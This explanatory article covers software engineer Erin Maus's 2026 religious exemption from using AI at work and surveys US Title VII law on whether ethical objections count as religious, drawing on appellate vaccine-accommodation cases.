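# Religious exemptions from using AI at work: the case of Erin Maus

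## What did Erin Maus ask for, and what did her employer grant?

A religious accommodation is a change to a work rule or duty that lets an employee follow a religious belief. In the United States, the usual examples are time off for the Sabbath, a place to pray, or permission to wear a hijab or a beard. In 2026, some employees began asking for permission to do their jobs without artificial intelligence. The idea became widely known through a request from Erin Maus, a 34-year-old software engineer in North Carolina, whose employer agreed in May 2026 that she could work without AI tools on religious grounds. Maus is a Unitarian Universalist. Her religion has no fixed creed and is based on shared values, such as the inherent worth of every person.

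Maus works for a large tech-entertainment company that she has described as progressive. She spent weeks preparing her case with an employment lawyer and a minister from her local congregation, according to ABP Live's *Techie Gets 'Religious Exemption' From Using AI At Work After Pope's Appeal*, and made the request in April. She argued, in the short version that has been published, that using AI did not fit her religious beliefs because of environmental and ethical concerns. Sargeant and VanFleteren (2026) report in *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* that she appealed to her religion's emphasis on the inherent worth of every person.

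A spokeswoman for the Unitarian Universalist Association told Business Insider that the faith had no specific doctrine on AI and that the association was working on a policy, according to YourTango's *Software Engineer Gets A Religious Exemption From Using AI At Work*. Maus was therefore arguing from her own understanding of what her religion's values require.

According to Futurism, the company approved Maus's request in mid-May. She now writes and reviews her code by hand, and says she recently finished a task as quickly as a colleague who used AI.

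Business Insider broke the story on 5 June 2026, in a report by Sarah E. Needleman whose headline began "She won a religious exemption from using AI at work". Jezebel published *Woman Successfully Nabs Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work* (2026) at 7:14 that evening, and its sister site The A.V. Club ran the same text. Gizmodo's *The Pope’s AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* followed later in June and focused on the Pope, as most later coverage has.

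### What the retellings blurred

The Pope's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI had nothing to do with the approval. Maus made her request in April, and the letter was not yet public when she got her answer. Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 25 May 2026, according to both FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* (2026), an alert from an employment law firm, and Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, date the letter to 15 May, so the Pope may have finished it in the same week that Maus got her answer. ABP Live's headline, which includes the words "After Pope's Appeal", has the order backwards.

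Gizmodo correctly noted in the body of its article that the approval came before the Pope's remarks, but the framing and quotations still make it easy to misread. The article quotes a legal expert, Jonathan Segal of the firm Duane Morris, from an interview in the trade newsletter HR Brew, *After Pope Leo XVI weighed in on AI* (the headline gets the Pope's number wrong). Segal was talking about employees who might cite the encyclical in future. He also acknowledged that employees could have made such requests before the letter appeared, but Gizmodo left that out.

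Maus is a Unitarian Universalist, not a Catholic, so Pope Leo's encyclical has no authority over her. Futurism mistakenly attributed it to his predecessor, Pope Francis.

Maus's employer, a private company, agreed to her request, and no court or government agency ruled on it. Saying that she "won" can mislead, because it suggests a contest decided by a judge. Sargeant and VanFleteren, who practise at the law firm Stinson, point out that the case sets no binding precedent, since the company acted voluntarily before anyone had made a legal claim. The A.V. Club made the same point. In an alert dated ten days after the Business Insider story, FordHarrison wrote that no appellate court had directly addressed a religious request not to use AI at work.

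The public record also doesn't show whether Maus's company ordered its engineers to use AI, scored them on their use of it, or merely encouraged it. The A.V. Club described an exemption from being "forced to work with AI", and ABP Live wrote of "AI-related requirements", but neither outlet gave details of any requirement.

### How well the facts are attested

The best evidence that the company granted Maus an accommodation is a confirmation email that few people have seen. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026), a Newsweek article, notes that Business Insider said it had reviewed the email. That makes the accommodation itself fairly secure as a fact, but the details of her reasons, her preparation and her speed at work rest mainly on what Maus told a reporter. Gizmodo, Futurism, YourTango, ABP Live and The A.V. Club all credit Business Insider, so their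 articles add no independent evidence.

Several things that a lawyer would want to know are not public:

- the name of the employer
- the text of the request
- the exact terms of the accommodation
- whether using AI had been compulsory for her

The closest available wording of the exemption comes from ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI and the law, which quotes a description of permission "to avoid using workplace AI on religious grounds". The phrase appears to be a journalist's and not the company's. Maus, a software engineer, says she reviews her own code by hand, but the phrase does not make clear whether she may decline to review code that a colleague produced with AI, or whether the permission covers AI features inside a search engine or a code editor. Solowey and colleagues, who advise employers, tell them to ask about this kind of scope and to state in writing that they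 may revisit an accommodation as business needs change. It is unknown whether Maus's employer did so, whereas reporters have described the limits of the exemption that the University of Kentucky gave an administrator in September.

### Why such requests arise now

Maus's case was the first that many people heard of, but lawyers had already noticed the issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) appeared on 8 April, the month in which she made her request. *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI, Faith Friction At Work* (Cullen, 2026) followed on 27 May, nine days before the Business Insider story. In it, Devjani Mishra, a lawyer for employers at Littler Mendelson, said clients were already receiving requests framed in religious terms. Other lawyers whom Cullen interviewed, on both sides of employment disputes, had not yet seen one. David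 Walton of Fisher & Phillips expected such claims to "fail miserably" because he saw no legitimate connection between AI and religion. Nobody has published a count of these requests, so there could be a handful or many more.

The likeliest cause is pressure from employers. Someone who dislikes AI has little reason to ask for an exemption while using it is optional, and at many companies it has stopped being optional. An AI mandate, meaning a rule or performance measure that requires employees to use AI tools, can take several forms. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went furthest. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, summoned the engineers who had not taken up AI tools to a Saturday meeting and fired those without a good reason, as Fortune (2025) reported. (Having just returned from a trip was a good reason.)

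The consulting firm Accenture requires staff who want a promotion to use its AI tools, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, has said so publicly, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things*. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule does not apply to staff in 12 European countries, employees on US federal contracts or some joint ventures. Meta now uses annual reviews to grade employees on how well they use AI, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026).

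Not every company is moving in this direction. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in 2025 that it would evaluate employees on their AI use. In April, *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, had dropped the measure.

Surveys show that working without AI has quickly become unusual, though not yet rare. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which discusses employers' mandates, cites Gallup's finding that 52% of US employees were using AI in their jobs at least a few times a year by May 2026, up from 21% in 2023. Gallup's latest figures, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, put that share at 53% in August, with 32% using AI at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Daily use is highest in the technology sector, at 44%. An engineer who works without AI therefore stands out more than most workers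 would, although more than half of her sector still does not use it daily. The figures do not show how many workers are required to use AI.

Gizmodo's article gave the first of these figures as 40%, which was about a year out of date. In *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp reports 40% for the second quarter of 2025 and 45% for the third.

### The law in outline

Maus's request falls under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work, including on grounds of religion. Title VII also requires employers to make reasonable changes for employees' religious beliefs and practices, up to a limit. The ban covers dismissal, pay and the "terms, conditions, or privileges" of a job, so it can apply when a company enforces its AI mandate through promotions or reviews.

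The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces Title VII. It publishes guidance, receives complaints that workers must file within strict time limits, and can sue employers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes one such suit, in which a federal court awarded $586,860 after a coal company refused to excuse a miner from a biometric scanner that tracked attendance. On 4 June 2026, the day before the Maus story broke, the agency released an enforcement plan that lists religious accommodation among its chair's priorities.

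Asking takes little formality. An employee has to make the employer aware that she needs a change for a religious reason, but the request need not be in writing and requires no "magic words", as the EEOC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. Maus's weeks of work with a lawyer and a minister went well beyond the minimum. Once an employer has the request, the case turns on three questions:

1. Does the employee have a sincerely held religious belief?
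2. Does that belief conflict with a duty or requirement of the job?
3. Can the employer accommodate it without undue hardship?

A sincerely held belief is one that the employee actually holds, whether or not it is true, reasonable or shared by others. The EEOC's *What You Should Know* defines religion to include beliefs that are new, uncommon or outside any formal church, so the lack of a Unitarian Universalist doctrine on AI did not disqualify Maus. The guidance excludes social, political and economic philosophies and personal preferences. Her environmental and ethical reasons come close to these exclusions, since many people with no religion hold the same ones.

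It is often hard to establish that a belief conflicts with a job duty when the duty involves AI. An engineer whose manager orders her to use a coding assistant plainly has a conflict, but one whose company only recommends it may not, because she can decline without breaking any rule. Courts have not yet settled how to treat jobs where AI is encouraged but not required, according to FordHarrison's alert. Nobody outside the company knows whether Maus was required to use AI or only encouraged to, and that difference matters a great deal to her case.

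An employer can refuse a religious accommodation that would cause it undue hardship. For decades, many courts counted anything more than a trivial burden as undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the case of a Christian mail carrier who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court ruled that the burden must be substantial in the overall context of the employer's business. Parts of the EEOC's web guidance still describe the older test, beneath a notice that *Groff* has replaced it.

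If an employer refuses an accommodation and the dispute reaches court, the employee must show that she had a sincere religious belief in conflict with a job duty, that she told her employer about it, and that the employer then dismissed, threatened or otherwise penalised her for not doing the duty, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's summary of the case law. Maus's employer accommodated her, so on the known facts she had nothing to sue over and no judge had reason to test her belief. The company's consent doesn't show whether it found her objection religious and sincere or simply decided that letting one engineer write code by hand was less trouble than arguing with her.

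## When does an ethical or environmental objection to AI count as religious?

Title VII protects Maus's environmental and ethical objection to AI only if it is also religious. The statute defines religion to include "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well ...", which covers much more than the duties a church lays down. But it does not define "religious", so judges and the EEOC have had to define it.

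### The legal definition

Under an EEOC regulation, 29 C.F.R. 1605.1, a moral or ethical belief about right and wrong is religious if a person sincerely holds it with the strength of traditional religious views. The person does not have to believe in a god. The agency took this test from two Supreme Court cases about men who refused military service.

When Daniel Seeger applied for exemption as a conscientious objector, the law excused only men who opposed war because of religious training and belief, and Congress had tied religious belief to a "Supreme Being". Seeger left open whether such a being existed but professed a religious faith in a purely ethical creed. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled in his favor, holding that a belief qualifies if its place in the holder's life is parallel to God's place in a conventional believer's life.

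Elliott Welsh went further and crossed out the reference to religious training on his form. He also won, in *Welsh v. United States* (1970). Four justices thought deeply held moral convictions could count as religious even when the person holding them was reluctant to call them religious, and a fifth agreed with the result for other reasons. The four would still have denied an exemption to anyone whose objection rested solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency.

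That limit is easy to apply to some objections to AI. An engineer who avoids coding assistants because they introduce bugs, or because she thinks her company pays too much for them, objects on grounds of policy. If she believes using them would be seriously wrong, her objection is closer to those of Seeger and Welsh.

Strong feeling alone does not make an objection religious, however. The EEOC's *Section 12* (2021), the chapter on religion in the agency's compliance manual, gives the example of Sylvia, who refuses to cover a tattoo of her favourite band's logo at work and tells her manager that the band is essentially her religion. The EEOC classes this as a personal preference, because her feelings do not relate to ultimate concerns such as life, death or right and wrong, and are not part of a moral or ethical system. In another example, Edward refuses to cover tattoos that express his servitude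 to the sun god Ra. His belief can be religious even though the group with which he practises this ancient Egyptian faith has fewer than ten members.

The manual doesn't bind courts, and it tells the agency's staff to use a "light touch" with such questions. Its main advice is to look at the employee's motive, since the same act can be religious for one person and secular for another. For example, two employees may keep the same diet, one for religious reasons and the other for her health or the environment, and only the first can claim a religious accommodation.

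This example seems to weaken Maus's case, because the EEOC lists environmental reasons as an example of secular ones. But a person can have both secular and religious reasons at once. Under the manual, a political view may also be religious, as long as it is part of a comprehensive system of religious belief and is not an "isolated teaching". The same presumably applies to environmental views.

The phrase "isolated teaching" comes from a list of three features that some courts look for when they have to decide whether a set of ideas is a religion at all:

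- It addresses fundamental and ultimate questions.
- It is comprehensive, a system of belief and not a single teaching.
- It has formal and outward signs, such as services, clergy or holidays.

The list goes back to *Africa v. Pennsylvania* (1981). Frank Africa, a prisoner, asked for a diet of raw food because he belonged to MOVE, a Philadelphia group that wanted people to live according to nature. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that MOVE was not a religion, finding little in its outlook beyond one governing idea about nature. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), the same court ruled against a hospital worker who refused a flu vaccine because he believed that people should not harm their own bodies. The court called his belief an isolated moral teaching.

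Someone whose objection rests only on the belief that AI is wrong would have the same difficulty as Fallon. Under *Welsh*, her objection could still count as religious if the conviction is deep enough and connects to a wider view of how to live. She would have to make that case herself, while Maus can point to an established religion.

### What Unitarian Universalists hold

Unitarian Universalism took its present form in 1961, when two liberal American denominations merged. Its congregations include Christians, Buddhists, humanists and people who don't believe in a god. For decades they affirmed seven principles, including the inherent worth and dignity of every person and respect for the interdependent web of all existence. In 2024 delegates to the Unitarian Universalist Association replaced the principles with a statement of shared values centred on love. The statement includes interdependence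 and a promise to protect the Earth from exploitation.

Both of Maus's grounds therefore clearly correspond to teachings of her religion. It also has ministers, congregations and Sunday services, so a court would probably accept that it is a religion.

Unitarian Universalism has much less teaching on AI itself. In June 2026 the Unitarian Universalist Association was still preparing a policy on AI, and the policy's main idea, according to YourTango, was that all technology should be ethical. Many engineers who use AI every day, including some Unitarian Universalists, would agree with that.

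The lack of a doctrine against using AI does little harm to Maus's legal claim. In an EEOC example, a Seventh-day Adventist is a vegetarian because she believes scripture requires it, and her diet counts as a religious practice even though other Adventists disagree. A policy from the Association against AI at work would be useful evidence for Maus, but a policy in favour of careful use would not defeat her claim. In either case, she would have to explain how a general value that every member shares leads her to a prohibition that few of them observe.

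### Maus's argument, step by step

The argument below is a reconstruction and is not in Maus's own words. It draws on Business Insider's one-sentence summary of her reasons, which Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026) reproduces, and on her reported appeal to the inherent worth of every person.

1. Her religion requires her to respect the worth of every person and to care for the natural world.
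2. Building and running AI systems harms people and the natural world.
3. Someone who uses AI at work takes part in that harm.
4. So her religion forbids her to use AI at work.

Nobody is likely to dispute that the duty to respect persons and nature is religious, but the claim that AI does harm is a factual one. Unitarian Universalist texts don't cover matters such as the electricity consumption of data centres, so Maus must have learned about them from the same sources as everyone else.

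Part of the factual claim is clearly true. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Developers trained well-known models on the work of writers, artists and programmers without asking them. It is much harder to say how large the damage is or whether the benefits outweigh it, and harder still to say what difference one engineer makes by writing her code by hand.

The answer also depends on the tool. Most of these complaints would not apply to a small model that runs on a laptop and was trained on licensed material. If Maus's objection depends on the harm, she should not object to that model.

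Maus might object to AI even if it did no environmental harm. She might think, for example, that handing a person's thinking over to a machine offends against human worth. That argument wouldn't depend on any factual claim about AI's environmental effects, so a cleaner data centre wouldn't refute it. The public record doesn't show whether she made this argument or the environmental one.

Even if Maus saves only a trivial amount of power by not using AI, she can still believe that she must not take part in a wrong, just as a pacifist can refuse to serve without thinking that his refusal will end the war. Calculations of one user's footprint are irrelevant to that kind of belief.

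In court, Maus would not have to prove that AI is harmful, because a religious belief can be protected even if it is false. But judges disagree about whether an objection is still religious when it depends on a fact the worker learned from a secular source.

### How the appeals courts divide

The closest precedents to an AI objection come from workers who refused Covid-19 vaccines or tests. Many of them based their refusal on a religious principle combined with a factual claim, as Maus may have done. In the United States, regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, set precedents that bind the federal trial courts in their own states unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

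Sherry Detwiler was responsible for privacy and health records at an Oregon hospital. As a Christian, she believed that her body was a temple of the Holy Spirit. The hospital excused her from vaccination but required a weekly nasal test using a swab treated with ethylene oxide, which she had read causes cancer. After praying about it, she refused the test and offered to give saliva samples or work from home. The hospital fired her in December 2021.

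Detwiler lost in the Ninth Circuit, which covers Oregon and other western states. Writing for a 2–1 majority in *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center*, Judge Seeborg (2025) accepted that her belief about her body was religious and sincere. But he reasoned that her refusal of the test depended on her belief that the swab was carcinogenic, which was secular because she had formed it by reading medical research.

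Seeborg required a nexus, or link, between a religious principle and the specific thing the employee refuses to do. It was not enough to connect a broad principle to a personal medical judgement through prayer alone. He imagined a woman who believes that her body is a temple, concludes that she must exercise every day, and reads that exercise works best in the morning. Her principle is religious, but it doesn't entitle her to skip early meetings. Seeborg feared that without such a rule, employees could present any preference as religious.

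Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who dissented, thought that almost any religious objection would fail if courts analyzed it this way. Some Christians refuse Covid-19 vaccines because they believe that the makers used cells from aborted fetuses. The Bible does not describe how vaccines are made, so these Christians also depend on a secular source for a disputed fact. Yet Seeborg called their objection a specific religious belief. VanDyke added that a claimant could easily evade the rule by saying that God had told her directly to refuse.

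VanDyke has the stronger argument. The fetal-cell objection and the swab objection have the same form, and the majority doesn't fully explain why only one is religious. The best reply on Seeborg's behalf is that the principles differ in breadth. "Take no part in abortion" covers a limited range of acts, while "do not harm your body" covers thousands and leaves the believer to settle nearly everything by her own judgement. But that is a difference of degree, and judges would have to decide when a principle is too broad to qualify.

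Detwiler asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear her case, and it refused on 15 April 2026 (*Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center*), although eight judges signed at least one of the two dissents. Judge Tung wrote in one of them that facts alone do not determine what a believer should do. For example, anyone can see that there are poor people, but a Christian's religion requires her to help them. Detwiler's colleagues took the test even though it involved the same chemical, and Tung thought her religion set her apart from them. Even the hospital, which has ties to the Seventh-day Adventist Church, argued that the court should not be testing whether beliefs were "truly religious".

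Several other circuits require less. In *Passarella v. Aspirus* (2024), the Seventh Circuit, in the Midwest, held that an objection can depend on secular considerations and still be religious. A worker's request only has to be based partly on some aspect of her religious belief, as long as the connection is plain. The First Circuit, in New England, accepted an objection about fetal cells in *Bazinet v. Beth Israel Lahey Health* (2024).

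In *Ringhofer v. Mayo Clinic* (2024), the Eighth Circuit revived the claims of workers who objected to testing as well as vaccination, including one who objected because she believed her body was a temple. VanDyke groups *Brokken v. Hennepin County* (2025), from the same circuit, with these decisions. Seeborg conceded that some of these courts had adopted a more lenient standard than his, which he called "far too permissive".

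All these rulings came at the start of a lawsuit, when a judge assumes the worker's account is true and decides only whether it describes a valid claim. A worker who gets past this stage has won only the right to continue the case.

#### North Carolina's own circuit

Maus works in North Carolina, so the Fourth Circuit's decisions would govern her case. That court has become steadily more favorable to workers. In *Barnett v. Inova Health Care Services* (2025), it accepted as religious a woman's belief that vaccination would be a sin against her body and against God. *Finn v. Humane Society of the United States*, decided in November 2025, involved employees who worked remotely. The court did not require them to explain how a particular tenet of their faith forbade vaccination, as long as their refusal derived from some aspect of their religious beliefs.

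Parker Poe, a law firm that defends employers, fairly summarizes *Finn* in the headline *Fourth Circuit Says Employee Has Light Burden in Tying Accommodation Request* (2025). The burden gets heavier later in the case, however. The law firm Poyner Spruill points out that the employees would still need evidence of their sincerity, and that the Humane Society could still win by showing undue hardship.

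On 31 March 2026, shortly before Maus made her request, the court decided *Jenkins v. Valley Health System*. Part of Jenkins's exemption request had no plausible connection to religion. The court let his case proceed based on the religious part, because an employee may object on both religious and non-religious grounds, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2026).

The fullest treatment of this question came on 31 August, after Maus had received her exemption, in the opinions reproduced in LAW.co's *Delsonya Wilkins-Bailey v. Essity Professional Hygiene North America, LLC* (2026). Wilkins-Bailey, a sales administrator at a hygiene company with an office in North Carolina, refused a Covid-19 vaccine. She cited the Bible, the Holy Spirit and "God's law" that she must protect her body. She also talked about her safety, natural and unnatural treatments, and the history of discrimination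 in medicine.

Essity, her employer, turned her down. In its letter, the company classed as secular both her belief that her body was a temple and her description of vaccines as "unethical". When the company's lawyer later questioned her, she agreed that vaccination was "a personal decision" and that her religion required her neither to refuse the vaccine nor to accept it. The trial judge ruled for Essity without a trial.

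The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one. Judge Henry Hudson wrote for the majority that secular motives do not cancel out religious ones. A religious belief mixed with political, scientific or moral ones was enough to send the question to a jury. The company had argued that a belief Wilkins-Bailey worked out for herself was only a preference. Hudson replied that many religions expect their members to work out what faith requires of them, and that some have no central canon. If Title VII protected only people who could point to a written rule, it would favour some religions over others.

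Hudson still required the belief to bind the believer, a limit that bears on how Maus put her case. He cited two New York cases from the 1810s in which the authorities wanted clergymen to testify. The court excused a Catholic priest who could not reveal a confession, but a Protestant minister who felt no religious duty to stay silent got no exemption. The majority thought a jury could liken Wilkins-Bailey to the priest, a generous reading given her "personal decision."

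Judge Henry Floyd dissented on that point. He agreed that a jury could find her belief about her body religious, but he thought her own contradictory testimony was not enough to show that the belief had led to her refusal. He would have accepted support from a third party or an expert witness. He warned that the majority's reasoning would let an employee quote Psalm 127, which calls it vain to rise early, and get a jury trial over her refusal to work before noon. HR Dive, a trade publication, notes that the majority left undue hardship for the trial court to decide, so Essity could still win.

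#### Where workers still lose

The Third Circuit has twice ruled much as Seeborg did. In *McDowell v. Bayhealth Medical Center* (2024), it upheld the dismissal of vaccine claims because the workers had not shown that their objections were religious rather than simply personal or medical. It did the same in *Gatto v. Johnson & Johnson Services* (2025), whose facts closely resemble Detwiler's. Both decisions are unpublished, so they do not bind later panels.

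The same court reasoned differently in January 2026, in a case against a hospital network that also involved swabs allegedly sterilised with a carcinogen. In an opinion by Judge Phipps (2026), the panel revived the claims of more than 100 employees because the swab test might be an unreasonable accommodation, as Mealey's reported in *Split 3rd Circuit Revives Hospital System Workers' Title VII COVID Shot Claims* (2026). An employer who excuses a worker from one duty can therefore still face a claim over the substitute.

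Workers also lose in the more lenient courts. In *Bowlin*, the Seventh Circuit found that three Illinois school employees had named no religious belief that weekly testing would violate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). They also lost on undue hardship, because excusing them would have forced the schools to break the governor's order. *Passarella* lets a worker mix religious and secular reasons, but *Bowlin* shows that she must still give a religious reason for refusing the specific thing she objects to.

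The Fourth Circuit's January 2026 decision in *Miller v. Charleston Area Medical Center* is a poor guide to what counts as religious, because the court decided the case on undue hardship. A respiratory therapist lost his job for refusing a vaccine, and the court ruled for the hospital because of the risk that he would infect patients. Bloomberg Law's *Respiratory Therapist Fails to Undo Vaccine Bias Loss on Appeal* (2026) quotes the judges as finding that risk alone sufficient. An engineer who writes code by hand poses no such risk, though she may burden her employer in other ways.

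*Detwiler* also does not stop every claim in the West. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived a nurse's suit because the trial court had overlooked a letter in which she explained her objection to the vaccine (Hoff, 2026, *9th Circ. Reinstates Vax Objector's Religious Bias Case*). The explanation an employee gives in her request can therefore decide whether she has a case.

Detwiler has asked the Supreme Court to bring the Ninth and Third Circuits into line with the other circuits (Mealey's, *Fired Administrator Asks High Court To Resolve Religious Bias COVID Testing Dispute*, August 2026). The Court turns down most petitions. On 5 October it refused one from a Christian worker in Minnesota who had lost a dispute over weekly COVID testing in the Eighth Circuit (Hoff, *Justices Won't Review Christian Worker's COVID Testing Case*, 2026).

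### Maus's request under each approach

Suppose Maus's employer had refused her an exemption and disciplined her for not using AI, and the dispute had gone to court. Suppose also that she had made the argument reconstructed above.

A judge who followed *Detwiler* would first ask which of Maus's beliefs conflicted with her job. Respect for persons and nature conflicts with using a coding assistant only if she also believes that the assistant does harm. She would have learned about that harm from journalists and researchers, just as Detwiler learned about ethylene oxide. The judge would probably call her belief about the harm a secular opinion and dismiss the case at the start.

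The breadth of her principle would make things worse. A belief in the inherent worth of every person and a duty to the Earth could support refusing to fly to a conference or work for an oil company, as well as refusing to use AI. Seeborg was worried about principles with so many possible uses.

Maus could improve her position in such a court by comparing herself to the Christians who object to fetal cells. They refuse a product because they believe a wrong went into making it, and Maus could refuse AI because its makers used people's work without consent. Seeborg treated the fetal-cell objection as religious even though it depends on a fact. His court might answer that respect for persons, unlike opposition to abortion, is not a specific teaching. It would then again have to decide when a belief is too broad.

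Maus could instead argue that her religion considers it wrong to hand human thought and craft over to a machine, regardless of any harm AI causes. This argument would be safer under *Detwiler* because her refusal would follow directly from a religious principle, without relying on research. She would have to believe it, and whether she does is a question of sincerity.

Maus would have a much better chance in the Fourth Circuit. The judges would give great weight to her assertion that the belief is an essential part of her faith. It would not matter that she also had secular reasons, that she had reached her conclusion by herself, or that the Association had no doctrine on AI. Hudson's remarks about religions without a central canon closely fit Unitarian Universalism. Even Floyd, who wanted stronger evidence, might have been satisfied, because Maus consulted a minister who could testify to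 the link between her religion and her refusal.

She could still lose on the wording of her request. *Finn* requires an employee to articulate a religious opposition. A letter about emissions and copyright that mentioned her congregation only in passing might not do that, and the published description of her objections as "environmental and ethical" suggests that hers may have been similar. Her reported appeal to the inherent worth of every person helps her case. A statement that her religion forbids her to use AI would help more, because saying she would rather not use it expresses only a preference.

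Unitarian Universalism raises a problem that did not come up in the vaccine cases. Wilkins-Bailey, Barnett and Detwiler all spoke of God, and the majority in *Wilkins-Bailey* relied on her references to the Bible, the Holy Spirit and God when it found the religious character of her refusal "self-evident". A Unitarian Universalist may mention none of them. *Seeger* and *Welsh* protect such a claimant in principle, and the majority cited both. But a judge may find it harder to separate religion from politics in an argument about human dignity and the climate that cites no scripture.

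Maus's claim would probably have survived an early attempt to dismiss it in North Carolina but failed in Oregon. *Barnett*, *Finn* and *Jenkins* had already been decided when her employer considered her request in April and May, so refusing it on the ground that her belief wasn't religious would have been risky. The lawyers and professors who spoke to Bloomberg Government that April thought employers should focus on whether an accommodation would be costly and not question the worker's beliefs.

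## How far may an employer question the belief and what it forbids?

An employer that accepts an objection as religious may still doubt that the employee really holds the belief, or that the belief forbids the task she has refused. Employers have some legal room to test whether a belief is genuine, but almost none to tell an employee what her religion requires. They can always ask exactly what she wants to avoid.

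### When an employer may doubt the employee

Employers and judges normally presume that an employee means what she says about her religion. The EEOC bases this presumption on the broad legal definition of religion, which protects beliefs an employer may never have encountered, so finding a belief strange is no reason to doubt it. An employer may ask for supporting information if it has an objective basis for doubt. A manager's hunch that an engineer just dislikes the new coding assistant would not be enough, but an email in which she said so might be.

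The agency's manual lists facts that can undermine an employee's credibility:

- She has behaved in a way that is markedly inconsistent with the belief.
- She is asking for a desirable benefit that people often want for secular reasons.
- The timing is suspicious, for example because she earlier asked for the same thing on secular grounds.
- The employer has some other reason to think her motive is not religious.

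None of these settles the matter by itself, and some are hard to apply to AI. An exemption from AI is an unusual benefit, because the employee gets no time off and may be rated lower at a company that grades staff on their use of the tools. Still, many programmers dislike AI for secular reasons and would welcome an exemption.

The timing of a request can count against an employee. Solowey and colleagues give the example of someone who complains about the effort of learning an AI tool, hears that using it is compulsory, and only then mentions religion. But a request that closely follows an AI mandate is not suspicious in itself, since the employee had nothing to be excused from before.

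Under the manual, a believer keeps her rights even if she follows her belief imperfectly, adopted it recently, observes it only at certain times, or hid it when she applied for the job for fear of discrimination. If an employer disputes her sincerity, EEOC investigators can ask when she took up the belief and how she has followed it, and can speak to her minister, family, friends or co-workers.

Rex Healthcare, a hospital company in Raleigh, North Carolina, paid $150,000 to settle a lawsuit over an employee's religious objection to vaccines. It had excused the employee, Heather Goeller, from the flu vaccine in 2019 and 2020 on religious grounds. Stradling reports in *UNC Rex Healthcare settles lawsuit that claimed religious discrimination over COVID vaccine* that Rex then turned down four requests for exemption from the Covid-19 vaccine and fired her. The EEOC sued, alleging that Rex had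 rejected her sincere belief that receiving vaccines was inconsistent with God's will. Rex denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on whether it had.

The settlement is a *Consent Decree* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, enforceable for two years. It requires Rex to adopt a policy under which reviewers ordinarily assume that an employee's belief is sincere and do not judge the reasons for holding it. A department outside the employee's chain of command must handle the request and explain any refusal in writing. If the employee asks for reconsideration, someone else in that department must review the request. The policy must cover all aspects of employment, not only patient care.

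The decree binds only Rex, but its rules on sincerity closely follow the EEOC's manual and are a fair guide to what the agency expects of other employers. Goeller's history also suggests that a company that excuses an engineer from one AI tool on religious grounds will find it hard to call her insincere when she objects to the next one.

### Two assistants at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired two executive assistants, Lori Gardner-Alfred and Jeanette Diaz, in March 2022 after both refused a Covid-19 vaccine on religious grounds. A federal judge ruled against both without a trial, finding no real evidence that either had a sincere religious objection. In *Gardner-Alfred v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed about Gardner-Alfred but not about Diaz.

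Gardner-Alfred said she had belonged for twenty years to the Temple of the Healing Spirit, which opposes invasive Western medicine. When the Bank's lawyer questioned her, she could not name anyone she had attended a service with, or remember whether she had attended more than five virtual services in five years. She first said nobody had sent her a link to a virtual service, then said the links came by email, but she never produced such an email.

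Her only document was a "vaccination exemption package" with a letter from the Temple's founder calling her a member "in excellent standing". An investigator for the Bank, who had no connection with the Temple, bought the same package for $487 and received a letter that said the same about him.

Gardner-Alfred had also had two operations, and she admitted that some of her past treatments, including dental implants, were against her beliefs. The judges said this inconsistency would not have been enough to defeat her claim without a trial. She lost because her account of her religion contradicted itself and she had no evidence of ever acting on it except by refusing the vaccine.

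The Bank had a good deal of evidence against Diaz as well. She is a Catholic who objects to vaccines made with cell lines from aborted fetuses. But she had attended a secular figure's webinar on surviving Covid, subscribed to at least eight anti-vaccine newsletters and requested a medical exemption at the same time as the religious one. Her pastor refused to sign a letter supporting her, so she signed it herself. She had also taken other medicines without checking whether their makers used fetal cells, and explained that she could take a medicine as long as she did not know.

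The appeals court held that a jury would have to weigh this evidence. Jurors might decide that Diaz was using religion as a cover for secular fears, or that she had both religious and secular objections. They could even count her pastor's refusal in her favour, since she held to her view against her own church. Judge Gerard Lynch pointed out that the Catholic Church regarded Martin Luther as a heretic, but nobody infers from this that Luther was insincere.

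Diaz's claims went back to the lower court for trial, as JURIST's *US federal court opens door for employees’ ‘religious accommodation’ vaccination suit* (2025) reported. She had enough evidence of her sincerity that a judge could not rule for her employer on that question without a trial, though she had not proved it. This gives employers a strong reason not to refuse an exemption solely because they doubt an employee's sincerity. Nathaniel Glasser, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told HR Dive (2026) that challenging sincerity was "a potentially risky endeavor".

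### A chatbot at home

An engineer who refuses AI at work on religious grounds might ask a chatbot for recipes in the evening. Whether that counts against her depends on what she believes. If she thinks that every use of AI wrongs other people and the Earth, using the chatbot is markedly inconsistent with her request. She could say that she had lapsed, and a jury might believe her if she had used it only twice. Daily use of a paid subscription would be much harder to explain.

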